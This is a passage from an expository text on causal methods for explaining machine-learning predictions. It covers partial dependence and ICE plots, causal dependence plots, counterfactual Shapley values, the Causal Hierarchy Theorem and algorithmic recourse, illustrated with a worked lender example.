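An attribute can have a score even if the algorithm never receives it as an input. Galhotra and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal investigation of an online shop that set its prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. Poorer customers tended to live farther away, so the pricing disadvantaged them even though income was not an input. An auditor who only varied the inputs one at a time could not vary income.

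### Individual curves and partial dependence

Statisticians were averaging individual curves before most of this causal work on explanation. In 2001 Jerome Friedman introduced the partial dependence plot, which shows how a predictor's average output changes with one input. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) plotted a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. It shows how the predictor's output changes as the chosen input takes a series of values and the case's other inputs stay at their recorded values. The partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves for all cases. Goldstein and colleagues wanted to see the separate curves because rising and falling ones can cancel in the average.

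In the lender example, the curve for an applicant without savings rises from 0.2 without a job to 0.3 with one, and the curve for an applicant with savings rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The partial dependence plot rises from 0.425 to 0.525, the same averages that came from overwriting the employment field. A regulator who relied on it would see only 0.10 of the total effect of 0.25.

A partial dependence plot can sometimes show the whole effect, and even the effect on the real outcome Y. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that its formula is the same as Pearl's formula for estimating an intervention from observational data,

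E[Y|do(X=x)] = Σ_c P(c) E[Y | X=x, C=c],

where C stands for the variables that the analyst adjusts for. A good predictor approximates the expected value of Y given all its inputs. Replacing that expectation with f, and letting C be all the inputs except X, gives the partial dependence plot. The causal reading is valid if C satisfies the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- No variable in C is an effect of X, whether direct or indirect.
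- The variables in C block every "back-door path" between X and Y, meaning every path in the causal diagram that has an arrow pointing into X. Roughly speaking, adjusting for C must remove any association that common causes of X and Y create.

Savings are an effect of employment, so the lender's plot fails the first part of the criterion. Zhao and Hastie call the criterion a fairly strong requirement, because a single input that responds to X violates it. They chose an example where it plausibly holds, the effect of air pollution on house prices in 506 suburbs of Boston. The other inputs included crime, the number of rooms and the distance to the city centre, and pollution probably does not cause any of them. The plots for three learning algorithms suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao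 and Hastie could not tell whether pollution caused the drop or whether some unmeasured difference between suburbs did.

### Letting the other inputs respond

The lender's plot goes wrong because it freezes savings. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, keep the idea of averaging individual curves but let the other inputs change as they would if X changed. They do this with an auxiliary causal model, an SCM of the inputs in which the predictor f supplies the equation for Ŷ. Given a dataset of cases, the procedure is as follows:

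1. Choose a case and a value x.
2. Infer the case's noise, set X to x, and recompute every input that depends on X.
3. Run the predictor on the new inputs and record the output.
4. Repeat for a series of values of x and join the outputs to make the case's individual counterfactual curve.
5. Do the same for every case and average the curves.

This kind of intervention produces a total dependence plot. By the averaging identity, the plot's average curve is the interventional mean E[Ŷ|do(X=x)], as long as the auxiliary model is correct and the cases represent the population. The next table compares the two kinds of curve for the lender's applicants, again assuming that a job never reduces savings.

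| Job and savings (X, Z) | Share of applicants | ICE curve, no job → job | Counterfactual curve, no job → job |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.35 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.514 |
| (0, 1) | 0.15 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0.45 → 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.425 → 0.525 | 0.35 → 0.60 |

The curves agree for the two middle groups, whose savings do not depend on having a job. The difference between the averages comes entirely from the other groups, which include people who save only if they have a job.

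Loftus and colleagues also define a natural direct dependence plot, which applies the same intervention, do(X=x), and then a second intervention that returns every variable downstream of X to its recorded value. They proved that the resulting curves are identical to ICE curves, so their average is the partial dependence plot. A case's ICE curve at x is the predictor's output when x replaces the recorded value of X and all the other inputs keep theirs. Natural direct dependence gives the predictor the same inputs, because do(X=x) can change only X and the variables downstream of it, and the second intervention restores the downstream ones.

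The proof does not use the back-door criterion, which Zhao and Hastie needed because they wanted to learn about the outcome, Y. The theorem is about the predictor's output, Ŷ. A partial dependence plot always shows a causal effect on Ŷ, but often only a direct one.

The main example in the paper shows how misleading a direct effect can be. It concerns parental income P, school funding F and the average starting salary of a school's graduates S, all in arbitrary units. P is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.5, and the other equations are

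F := 2P³ + U_F and S := F − P² + U_S,

where both noise terms are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Richer parents mean better-funded schools and, through funding, higher salaries, but the direct effect of income on salaries is negative.

Suppose a predictor has learned the salary equation exactly, so that Ŝ = F − P². A school with P = 1 and F = 2.1 has a predicted salary of 1.1. To find what the prediction would have been with P = 0.5, we first infer that U_F = 2.1 − 2 = 0.1. Funding would then have been 2 × 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.35, and the prediction would have been 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. The ICE curve leaves funding at 2.1 and gives 2.1 − 0.25 = 1.85. So halving parental income lowers the prediction by 1.0 if funding changes with it, but raises the prediction by 0.75 if funding is held fixed. The averages also differ, since as P goes from 0 to 1.5, the total dependence plot goes from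 0 to 4.5, while the partial dependence plot falls from about 1.69 to −0.56.

Loftus and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on data from these equations. For the random forest, income appeared to matter little in the partial dependence plot, especially below P = 1, but total dependence rose more strongly. The forest's direct dependence on income was also positive, although the true direct effect is negative.

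The two kinds of plot can also show opposite trends on real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements of proteins in human cells to predict the level of one protein from the others. They used a published causal diagram to explain how the prediction depended on the enzyme PKA. Total dependence rose with PKA, while partial dependence fell, as did the curves in two other standard plots that do not use a causal model. A biologist who used the standard plots to plan an experiment in which the other proteins were free to respond would expect the wrong direction of change.

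The auxiliary model can also include variables that the predictor does not use, as long as they affect its inputs. This is useful for audits. A company that cares only about accuracy may have no causal model, but a regulator can supply one and use it to see how the company's predictor responds to a variable it never receives, such as a protected characteristic.

### Images

Photographs are harder because their inputs are pixels, and explanations in terms of pixels are not very useful. In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) instead build the causal model from properties of the scene. They ask, for example, how a classifier would have judged a woman's face if she had had a beard. They assume a causal diagram linking such properties and train a small neural network for each property to estimate its probabilities from its causes. To intervene, they fix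 one property, keep those that do not depend on it, and draw new values for those that do. An image generator then has to produce a picture that has the new properties but otherwise resembles the original. The effect of the intervention for that image is the average of the classifier's outputs over many such pictures.

Parafita and Vitrià's method skips abduction. For a property with three categories, many different rules can turn noise into a category with the right probabilities. When an intervention changes those probabilities, each rule may give a different counterfactual for the same noise. They did not want an arbitrary rule to influence the explanation, so they drew fresh noise for everything downstream of the intervention.

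In the lender example, this would mean giving every applicant a 60% chance of savings under X=1. The average would still be 0.60, as with an encoder that ignores the evidence, but every applicant's expected score would also be 0.60, which breaks the consistency rule. The average is also only reliable if there are no hidden common causes. In the confounded population described earlier, the network would learn that 83% of jobholders save, give everyone that chance, and put the average at 0.715. Parafita and Vitrià also suggest giving more weight to counterfactuals that are likely or that resemble the original. That may help to explain a single image, but the weighted average would generally no longer equal the interventional mean.

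They tested the method on 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 artificial images that contains every combination of six properties, so that they could look up counterfactual images instead of generating them. They invented a causal structure in which an invisible "type" influenced the floor colour, and trained a classifier to predict the type. For one misclassified image, they drew 100 counterfactuals for each value of each property. Only changing the floor colour corrected the mistake, which fits the causal structure they had invented.

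The answer can't be looked up for real photographs, and Parafita and Vitrià found no existing generator that met their requirements. Two of the generators they considered had learned to avoid unrealistic pictures. If the requested picture was of a woman with a moustache, such a generator might leave out the moustache or make the face less feminine, and an explanation based on the result would attribute the effect of other changes to the moustache. Image generators have improved a great deal since 2019, but a realistic picture can still contain changes that the intervention would not have caused.

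### Dividing the credit for one prediction

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, apply the argument to Shapley values. They start with the effect of a set of variables S in a case with evidence e,

effect(S) = Ŷ − E[Ŷ_{S=s′} | e],

where s′ stands for the values that S has in another case drawn at random. This compares the actual output with what it would have been if S had taken more typical values. A variable's contribution to a set is the change in this effect when the variable joins the set. Its counterfactual Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which variables could join.

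An applicant with a job but no savings has a score of 0.3. If a job never reduces savings, he would not save without the job either.

- Replacing his employment status with a random person's gives an average score of 0.25, so the effect of employment alone is 0.05.
- Replacing his savings gives 0.525, so the effect of savings alone is −0.225.
- Replacing both gives the population's average score of 0.475, so their joint effect is −0.175.

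Employment contributes 0.05 whether it is added before or after savings, so its counterfactual Shapley value is 0.05. The value for savings is −0.225, and the two values add up to the difference between his score and the population average.

Interventional Shapley values instead use the average score if everyone had his job, or his lack of savings, or both. They credit his job with 0.0875 because jobs increase savings on average, even though his own job had no such effect. In fact they give every jobholder 0.0875. The counterfactual values are 0.05 for the 40% of jobholders without savings and 0.1125 for the 60% with savings, and the average of these is

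0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1125 = 0.0875.

Here, then, averaging the counterfactual values recovers the interventional one, but the interventional value cannot tell the two kinds of jobholder apart.

Lee and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether this matters for image classifiers. The first used coloured handwritten digits. Colour was strongly related to the digit, but every 0 was entirely white, so changing its hue had no effect on the image. One classifier received the images in colour and the other in greyscale. Shapley values based on observed associations were the same for both classifiers. Interventional values for hue were correctly zero for the greyscale classifier, but they were nonzero for the colour classifier, even on images of 0. Counterfactual values for hue were also zero for the greyscale classifier, and for the colour classifier on images of 0, their range included zero.

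The second experiment tested two classifiers that judged whether celebrities in photographs had their mouths open. In its SCM, 90% of people open their mouths exactly when they smile, 5% always keep them closed and 5% always have them open. Someone who smiles with a closed mouth must therefore belong to the group that always keeps it closed, so the smile did not affect the mouth. One classifier learned from ordinary data and could use smiles as a clue. For the other, the researchers reweighted the data so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated. For a smiling man with a closed mouth, only the counterfactual values for smiling were positive in the ordinary classifier and not detectably different from zero in the reweighted one. The researchers also sampled 20 images from each combination of smile and mouth, and found the same contrast for smiles with closed mouths and for open mouths without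 smiles.

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the SCM themselves and judged the explanations against their own expectations. The results are good evidence that counterfactual values can reflect facts about individual cases that interventional values average away. The experiments did not test how well anyone could compute counterfactual values for a system whose SCM is unknown.

### Where the causal model comes from

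One objection to computing counterfactuals is that someone has to supply the causal model. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) raises this objection to causal dependence plots, because the structural causal model can be hard to identify in real applications. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* adds that existing causal explanations assume the features and the predictions have no unmeasured common causes. This is a poor assumption for properties of an image that people can name, such as a smile, because whatever causes the smile may also change other parts of the image.

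Lee and colleagues proved a strong version of the objection for their own method. When all variables have two values and every combination of them can occur, observational data alone give no information about counterfactual Shapley values. Experiments may not determine these values either. For example, an investor might choose whether to buy a stock or bet against it, and make money half the time either way. The returns might depend on whether the stock rises or falls, with each equally likely, so that the opposite choice would have turned every gain into a loss. Or they might depend on an unrelated coin flip, so that the choice makes no difference. The success rates are the same in both cases, but the choice explains a gain only in the first.

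Defenders of the approach reply that an analyst does not need to know the whole SCM or settle on one. Causal dependence plots require a model only of the feature in question and the inputs it affects, not of Y. LEWIS can work from a causal diagram without the equations. If the diagram lets an analyst estimate interventions from past data, LEWIS gives upper and lower limits for its scores. If raising an attribute also never turns an approval into a refusal, it can give exact values. Lee and colleagues fit two neural causal models to the same data and diagram, one that minimizes an attribution and one that maximizes it, and report the range.

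Loftus and colleagues also vary the diagram. In the salary example, they considered that parental income might have no effect on school funding and plotted the range of curves between that model and the original. For a breast-cancer dataset, they used an algorithm that infers causal diagrams from data. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the algorithm could not determine the direction of the link between cell size and cell shape, so they checked how much the plots depended on that direction. They also argue that a causal explanation requires causal assumptions. For example, a regulator who reads a partial dependence plot as the total effect of employment is assuming that jobs do not affect savings.

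A sensitivity analysis of the lender example shows which answers depend on which assumptions. If jobs might have no effect on savings, steady work could raise the average score by anything from 0.10 to 0.25. Now suppose an experiment has shown how often people save with and without jobs, but we drop the assumption that a job never reduces savings. The average score under X=1 stays at 0.60, so the lender could still give the regulator a single number. The rejected applicant's expected score could be anywhere from 0.514 to 0.729, so the lender could give the applicant a range. The top figure requires that everyone who saves without a job would stop saving if they got one.

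Such a range is only as reliable as the models used to compute it. Loftus and colleagues warn that their bands are not confidence regions and show that a wrong auxiliary model can produce a misleading plot. If every candidate model omits the same common cause, they may all give the same wrong answer.

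## The case for estimating interventions directly

When the lender drops the assumption that a job never reduces savings, the rejected applicant's expected score under X=1 becomes a range, but the regulator's figure stays at 0.60. A regulator who wants only that figure could reasonably ask why anyone should model counterfactuals. Giving every applicant an answer requires assumptions about how different people would respond to a job, and by the averaging identity those assumptions drop out of the mean. Estimating E[Ŷ|do(X=x)] directly would be simpler because it doesn't require them.

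One way to estimate the effect of an intervention directly is to run an experiment. A government could give jobs to a random sample of people, wait for their savings to respond, run the predictor on them and average the scores. Another way is to use a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal diagram together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The original calculation of the regulator's 0.60 worked this way, using only the savings rate with a job and the predictor f, without the noise U_Z. According to a short note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, trials or causal Bayesian networks are enough for interventional quantities, but counterfactuals require structural equations or at least some of their properties.

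### Coupling

Experiments can establish two facts about the savings equation: 30% of people would save without a job, and 60% would save with one. These rates do not determine the coupling, which is how often each combination of the two outcomes occurs in the same person.

So far there have been three types of saver. A fourth type saves only without a job, perhaps because a steady wage makes a safety cushion seem unnecessary. Let d be this type's share of the population. To keep the rates at 0.3 and 0.6, the share who save regardless must be 0.3 − d, the share who save only with a job 0.3 + d, and the share who never save 0.4 − d. Any d from 0 to 0.3 will do. The rejected applicant, who has neither a job nor savings, either saves only with a job or never saves, so his expected score with a job is

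0.3 + 0.5 × (0.3 + d)/0.7.

The table compares three couplings.

| | A job never reduces savings (d = 0) | Savings with and without a job are independent (d = 0.12) | Everyone who saves without a job stops when they get one (d = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save regardless | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Save only with a job | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Save only without a job | 0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Never save | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
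| Score under do(X=1), now no job and no savings | 0.514 | 0.600 | 0.729 |
| Score under do(X=1), now no job but savings | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
| Score under do(X=1), everyone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the outcomes are independent, the applicant's lack of savings gives no information about what he would do with a job, so the answer for him is the same as for the population. The average for everyone stays at 0.60 when d changes, because raising d by 0.1 adds 0.025 to the average through jobless people without savings and subtracts 0.025 through jobless people with savings.

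Suppose the government assigns jobs to a million people by lottery. Its records will show how half of them save with a job and how the other half save without one, but never both for the same person. A larger lottery would make the estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 more precise but provide no information about d. The two dealers in *What is a Counterfactual* also differ only in their coupling, so no record of wins could tell them apart. To learn d, one would have to see each person both with and without a job while everything else stayed the same. This is impossible with people, but an analyst can rerun some computer programs, including many language models, with the same random numbers.

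A wrong coupling does not bias the average as long as the savings rates are right. The argument against modelling counterfactuals is therefore mainly that it adds work without helping the regulator and gives false precision. It produces a score for each applicant, such as 0.514, that a reader could easily mistake for a finding. It also introduces an encoder, which can bias the average if it infers the noise badly.

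### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The lender's problem is typical. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) says that the counterfactual level of Pearl's ladder "collapses" to the interventional level if every SCM that has the same observed variables as the true SCM, and matches it on every intervention, also matches it on every counterfactual. Experiments could then answer any counterfactual question. The paper's Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that the levels almost never collapse.

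"Almost never" means here that the SCMs for which a collapse occurs have "measure zero". Bareinboim and colleagues count two SCMs as the same if they give every counterfactual the same probability. When there are finitely many variables with finitely many values, a finite list of probabilities then describes each SCM, which makes it a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. The points at which a collapse occurs have zero volume in this space, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

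The savings equation illustrates this. The possible pairs of savings rates form a square, with the rate without a job on one axis and the rate with a job on the other. At every point inside the square, more than one coupling fits the rates. The rates determine the coupling only on the edges, where one of them is 0 or 1, and the edges have no area. If nobody saves without a job, for example, everyone who saves with a job must be saving because of it.

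Bareinboim and colleagues prove the theorem for counterfactuals by taking two noise settings that lead to different responses and swapping the responses with a small probability, which leaves every interventional probability unchanged. Raising d has the same effect. It replaces equal numbers of people who always save and people who never save with people who save only with a job and people who save only without one.

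Two such SCMs can differ as much as possible. In one of their examples, which resembles the earlier one about the investor, half of all patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. In one SCM the treatment makes no difference to anyone, while in the other it determines whether each patient lives or dies. The probability that a treated patient who died would have survived without the treatment is 0 in the first SCM and 1 in the second.

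The theorem has two limits. It guarantees that experiments leave at least one counterfactual question open, but they may settle many others, such as the average effect on people without jobs. It also concerns SCMs in general, and people do not choose an SCM's mechanisms at random. For example, the levels collapse if X is a coin flip and Y := X. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related theorem in which the exceptional SCMs form a "meager" set, meaning one that is negligible in a topological sense. But the paper also gives fully deterministic SCMs as a simple case of collapse, and deterministic systems are common in computing.

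Ibeling and Icard point out that researchers sometimes defend a causal assumption by arguing that it excludes only a measure-zero set of possibilities. This argument does not work for the assumption that a job never reduces savings, because that assumption keeps only d = 0 and excludes every other value. Researchers would have to justify it using what they know about jobs and savings.

Estimating interventions also requires assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the interventional level never collapses to the observational one, not just that it almost never does. In their example, doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. *The Causal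 Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about interventions is missing from observational data. For a family of SCMs with n binary variables, specifying the effects of interventions could take a number of extra bits proportional to n², even with unlimited observational data.

An experiment can supply the missing information about interventions. A randomised trial of the drug would give the 25% and the 40%, but no trial could show which of the two SCMs describes the treated patient who died.

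### Neural networks that fit the same data

Researchers who use a neural network as an SCM usually train it only to reproduce the observed data. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman illustrate the danger of this with two models in which a coin flip sets T to 0 or 1 and the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1.

- In the first model, Y = U when T=1 and Y = U − 1 when T=0.
- In the second model, Y = U when T=1 and Y = −U when T=0.

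Both models make Y uniform between 0 and 1 when T=1, and between −1 and 0 when T=0, so a network could learn either. If we observe T=0 and Y = −0.2, then under the first model U was 0.8, and Y would have been 0.8 had T been 1. Under the second model U was 0.2, and Y would have been 0.2. Over all cases with T=0, the average value of Y under T=1 is 0.5 in both models.

The second model reverses the noise when T=0. One can reverse it in the savings equation too. Let U_Z be uniform between 0 and 1, and let people save without a job if U_Z is below 0.3. If they save with a job when U_Z is below 0.6, a job never reduces savings. If they instead save with a job when U_Z is above 0.4, 60% still do so, but nobody saves both with and without a job. The rejected applicant's expected score then rises from 0.514 to 0.729.

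When the noise has two or more dimensions, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman have a general recipe for building a rival model. Suppose the true mechanism is Y = g(U, T), where U consists of two independent standard normal numbers. (One can convert other kinds of noise to this form.) Split the possible values of T into two sets, A and B, choose a rotation R, and define

g′(U, T) = g(U, T) if T is in A, and g(R(U), T) if T is in B.

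Rotating two independent standard normal variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the rotation does not change the distribution of Y at any value of T. But in a counterfactual from A to B, the noise is now inferred in one orientation and used in another. The two models therefore give different counterfactual answers unless rotating the noise makes no difference to g, in which case a single number would have been enough to represent the noise.

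For instance, a portrait generator might use one noise number for the tilt of the head and another for the lighting. If we modify the generator to rotate the noise by a quarter turn whenever the person smiles, the two numbers swap roles in smiling portraits. Those portraits are as realistic and varied as before, but adding a smile to a portrait of someone with a tilted head might also straighten the head and change the lighting.

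This construction works even with unlimited data, a known causal diagram and no hidden common causes. Under those conditions, observing T and setting T give the same distribution of Y, so experiments on T would not help.

### What each kind of causal model can answer

Bjøru and colleagues set out what an analyst can calculate with different amounts of causal knowledge. A full SCM, which includes the equations and the noise distribution, gives exact counterfactuals. A partial SCM, which leaves the noise distribution unspecified, gives an interval for each counterfactual. The most cautious partial SCM allows every possible response to a variable's causes, just as the four types of saver cover every possible response to a job. A causal Bayesian network gives only interventional answers.

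Their method explains an image classifier through concepts, such as grey hair, that people can recognise in a picture. For a question about everyone, with no evidence, they need only the interventional probability of each prediction and no SCM. For a subgroup that shares a prediction, they average counterfactuals over its n images:

P(Ŷ_x = y′ | group) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i P(Ŷ_x = y′ | image i).

This is the averaging identity applied within a group. It gives the probability that setting the concept to x would change the group's prediction to y′.

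They demonstrated the method on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as age, glasses and makeup. One classifier predicted whether people looked young and another whether they looked attractive. They used a language model to help choose the directions of the arrows in the causal diagrams, and an image-editing network to produce the counterfactual photographs.

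Of the people without grey hair whom the first classifier called young, it would have called 31.8% old if they had had grey hair. The figure was 58.0% for men and 18.1% for women. These estimates do not depend on how concepts affect each other, because grey hair affects no other concept in the diagram. Age does affect grey hair and glasses, and makeup affects the appearance of the nose and eyebrows, so the answers to the questions in the next table depend on the SCM. The last column gives the answers if the concepts do not affect each other.

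| Change and the resulting prediction | Full SCM | Interval over all SCMs that fit | Concepts treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people become old; prediction changes from young to old | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 | 0.966 |
| Young women put on makeup; prediction changes from unattractive to attractive | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 | 0.353 |
| One young woman becomes old; prediction changes from young to old | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0 |

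For the single photograph, a causal Bayesian network gave 0.137. It estimates a slightly different quantity, because it draws new values for grey hair and glasses after the change in age without using what the original photograph shows. The result falls inside the interval, at the opposite end from the full SCM's.

The intervals are much narrower than the rejected applicant's. This could support either the criticism that the full SCM was unnecessary here or the defence that its assumptions did little damage, but neither conclusion automatically carries over to other questions. Bjøru and colleagues warn that when the evidence is unlikely, a counterfactual probability may range from 0 to 1, and that two SCMs that fit the data may then give opposite explanations, each with certainty. The intervals also rest on the assumption that the diagram and the edited photographs are accurate. The editing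 network produced poorer images of grey hair, for example, which may have contributed to the 31.8%.

An analyst has to add a lot to the data to obtain a full SCM, as Bjøru and colleagues' example shows. In their diagram, grey hair depends on age and gender. With two ages and two genders, there are 16 possible response patterns, from never having grey hair to always having it. The data provide only four rates of grey hair, one for each combination of age and gender. They ruled out patterns such as having grey hair when young but not when old, leaving five. The four rates, together with the requirement that the shares of people with each pattern add up to 1, are just enough to determine the five shares. In the resulting SCM, 77% of people would not have grey hair at any age, which reflects how rare it is in celebrity photographs.

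### Advice for rejected applicants

Algorithmic recourse is advice to people who have received a bad decision about what they could do to get a better one. It is a hard test for interventional methods because the advice is for one person. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that in general, whatever data they have, nobody can guarantee that the advice will work without knowing the true structural equations. The exception is an action that affects no other variable. The proof uses two SCMs that make the same predictions about all observations and interventions. For one individual, however, one SCM predicts that a variable would have been 0 and the other predicts K, where K can be any whole number.

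They then compared two ways of handling unknown equations. Their individualised method assumes that noise is additive and normal, computes the person's counterfactual under many possible equations, and averages the results. Their subpopulation method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates an action's average effect on people who match the individual on the characteristics that the action cannot change. The later *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) notes that subpopulation recourse "only assumes knowledge of the causal graph".

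For the lender's rejected applicant, the subpopulation method would have to leave out his lack of savings, because a job could change it. Nothing else distinguishes him from other applicants, so the estimate for him would be the regulator's figure of 0.60.

Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people, whose true counterfactuals they could calculate. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that would have worked. The brackets show the average cost, which is how much the person has to change, as a percentage of each variable's range. The two single-model methods estimate one set of equations and assume it is correct.

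| Simulation | True equations | Single linear model | Single flexible model | Individualised, many models | Subpopulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, linear | 100 (10.9) | 100 (11.0) | 90 (10.7) | 100 (12.2) | 89 (12.1) |
| 3 variables, non-linear with additive noise | 100 (20.1) | 54 (20.6) | 91 (20.6) | 100 (21.9) | 98 (26.0) |
| 3 variables, noise not additive | 100 (13.2) | 98 (14.0) | 70 (13.2) | 95 (13.4) | 100 (13.6) |
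| Loans, linear classifier | 100 (15.8) | 19 (15.4) | 41 (15.6) | 100 (18.0) | 94 (23.7) |
| Loans, neural network | 100 (11.0) | 80 (11.0) | 87 (11.1) | 100 (11.7) | 95 (12.0) |
| Loans, random forest | 100 (15.2) | 94 (15.6) | 92 (15.1) | 100 (16.3) | 100 (17.9) |

Relying on a single estimated SCM often failed badly. With the linear loan classifier, a single linear model gave advice that worked for only 19% of people. The subpopulation method's advice always worked for at least 89%, and it did better than the individualised method when noise was not additive. Its advice usually required larger changes, since it has to work for a whole group. In the linear simulation, even a version that used the true interventional distribution succeeded only 90% of the time, so better estimates would not have eliminated the failures.

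Both new methods outperformed the single-model methods partly because they recommended actions that were expected to clear the approval threshold by a margin. The success rate fell when Karimi and colleagues reduced that margin. With 100 runs per setting, the difference between 95% and 100% is also too small to support a strong conclusion. The clearest result is that an average over similar people can predict one person's outcome better than a precise counterfactual computed from the wrong equations.

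The test assumed that each person's noise would stay the same after they acted. Karimi and colleagues suggest this is reasonable if the noise mostly represents lasting facts about the person. If it also represents circumstances that may change before the next application, such as the state of the economy, they consider the interventional version more appropriate. An applicant who asks what to do next year may therefore need an interventional answer even if the lender has a perfect SCM.

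### Assumptions that fix the coupling

Defenders of counterfactual models reply that analysts usually know enough about a mechanism to rule out certain couplings. Some fairly simple assumptions rule out all but one, though these assumptions differ in how fully data can test them.

The assumption that a job never reduces savings, an example of monotonicity, sets d to 0 and gives the rejected applicant exactly 0.514. An experiment could refute this assumption by finding a group, defined by facts a job could not have changed, in which jobs lower the savings rate. Finding no such group would not confirm it, however. The lender's overall rates of 0.3 and 0.6 are consistent with monotonicity, but also with 30% of people losing their savings when they get a job.

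For continuous outcomes, Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove a similar result. Suppose Y and its noise are single numbers, Y increases with the noise for every value of T, and there are no hidden common causes. Then, given some smoothness conditions, the data determine all the counterfactuals. A case keeps its rank when T changes, so someone at the 80th percentile of outcomes under T=0 would also have been at the 80th percentile under T=1. In the example with two models, −0.2 is at the 80th percentile of outcomes under T=0, so the counterfactual is 0.8, as in the first model.

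No experiment on T can test the assumption that everyone keeps their rank, so the justification has to come from knowledge of the mechanism. For any two smooth distributions of outcomes, there is a model that preserves everyone's rank and another that reverses it, and both fit perfectly.

Additive noise is a stronger assumption and is easier to refute. If Y = g(T) + U, changing T shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount, so the distribution of Y must have the same shape at every value of T. If outcomes are more spread out under T=1 than under T=0, the assumption is false. But the assumption can also be false when the shapes match. In the same example, the distribution of Y has the same shape at both values of T, but only the first model has additive noise, and we can't tell from the data which model is right.

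If a mechanism is invertible, meaning bijective in its noise, its equations and the observed data determine the noise exactly. But when the noise has more than one dimension, invertibility does not determine the equations, because the rotated model is invertible whenever the original is. An image model can therefore reconstruct every photograph perfectly and still give the wrong counterfactuals.

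Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to check whether a set of assumptions is strong enough to determine counterfactuals. They train one model on the data, then train a second under the same assumptions to fit equally well while disagreeing with the first about counterfactuals as much as possible. They tried this on a simulation that met the conditions of their theorem and modelled the thickness and brightness of handwritten digits. The second model began to fit worse as soon as it was pushed to disagree.

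Another simulation used two-dimensional noise and an invertible mechanism. The second model fitted well until its counterfactuals differed from the first model's by about as much as a typical counterfactual differs from the original observation. An error of that size would make the counterfactuals useless for most purposes. The test can expose an ambiguity, but if it finds no disagreement, the training may have missed one. The test also cannot show that the shared assumptions are true.

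### When a range is enough

An analyst who distrusts all these assumptions can report the range of answers that fit the data, though whether this helps depends on the question. The rejected applicant's expected score with a job is at least 0.514 under every coupling, well above his present 0.2. But he would score either 0.3 or 0.8, and the lender approves only people who score at least 0.5. His chance of approval is between 43% and 86%, so he can't tell whether approval would have been more likely than not.

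The drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues has a more useful range. Their SCM implies that the drug would have saved about 2% of the untreated patients who died. Without the SCM, one can bound this share by combining a trial with hospital records. The trial shows that 25% of all patients would survive if everyone took the drug. In the records, 21.5% of patients already take it and survive, which leaves at most 3.5% who do not take it but would survive if they did. Another 48.3% are untreated and died. Even if the entire 3.5% belonged to this group, the drug would have saved only 7% of them. A doctor can therefore conclude that withholding the drug caused few of these deaths, without knowing the coupling.

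Extra measurements can also narrow a range. Suppose half the lender's applicants come from families that never saved, and an experiment finds that 0% of this half have savings without a job and 40% have savings with one. In the other half, the rates are 60% and 80%. The overall rates are still 30% and 60%, but now at most 10% of people, rather than 30%, can lose their savings by getting a job. For someone with neither a job nor savings, the range for the expected score with a job shrinks from 0.514–0.729 to 0.514–0.586. This rules out the independent coupling, which gave 0.600, without any assumption about how individuals respond.

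If the lender also knows which kind of family the rejected applicant comes from, it can give a more specific answer. For an applicant whose family never saved, the answer is exactly 0.5, because nobody from such a family saves without a job, so only one coupling is possible. For an applicant from the other half, the answer could still be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.8.

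## The case that a model you can rerun removes the difference

An employment lottery can't reveal the coupling, because nobody lives through the same years both with and without a job. But a trained network's weights are fixed, so an analyst who has them can run an input, change one thing, run it again and compare the two outputs. On this view, the choice between modelling counterfactuals and estimating interventions matters for people but not for models, because the analyst can measure the counterfactual for each case and average the differences to get the average effect.

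### Running the same case twice

The lender's predictor has no noise and uses only two inputs. To find out what the rejected applicant would have scored with a 1 in the employment field, an analyst enters a 1 and gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Abduction is unnecessary because the record contains everything f depends on. Repeating this for every applicant and averaging the scores gives the interventional mean for the employment field, 0.525, without a causal model or an encoder.

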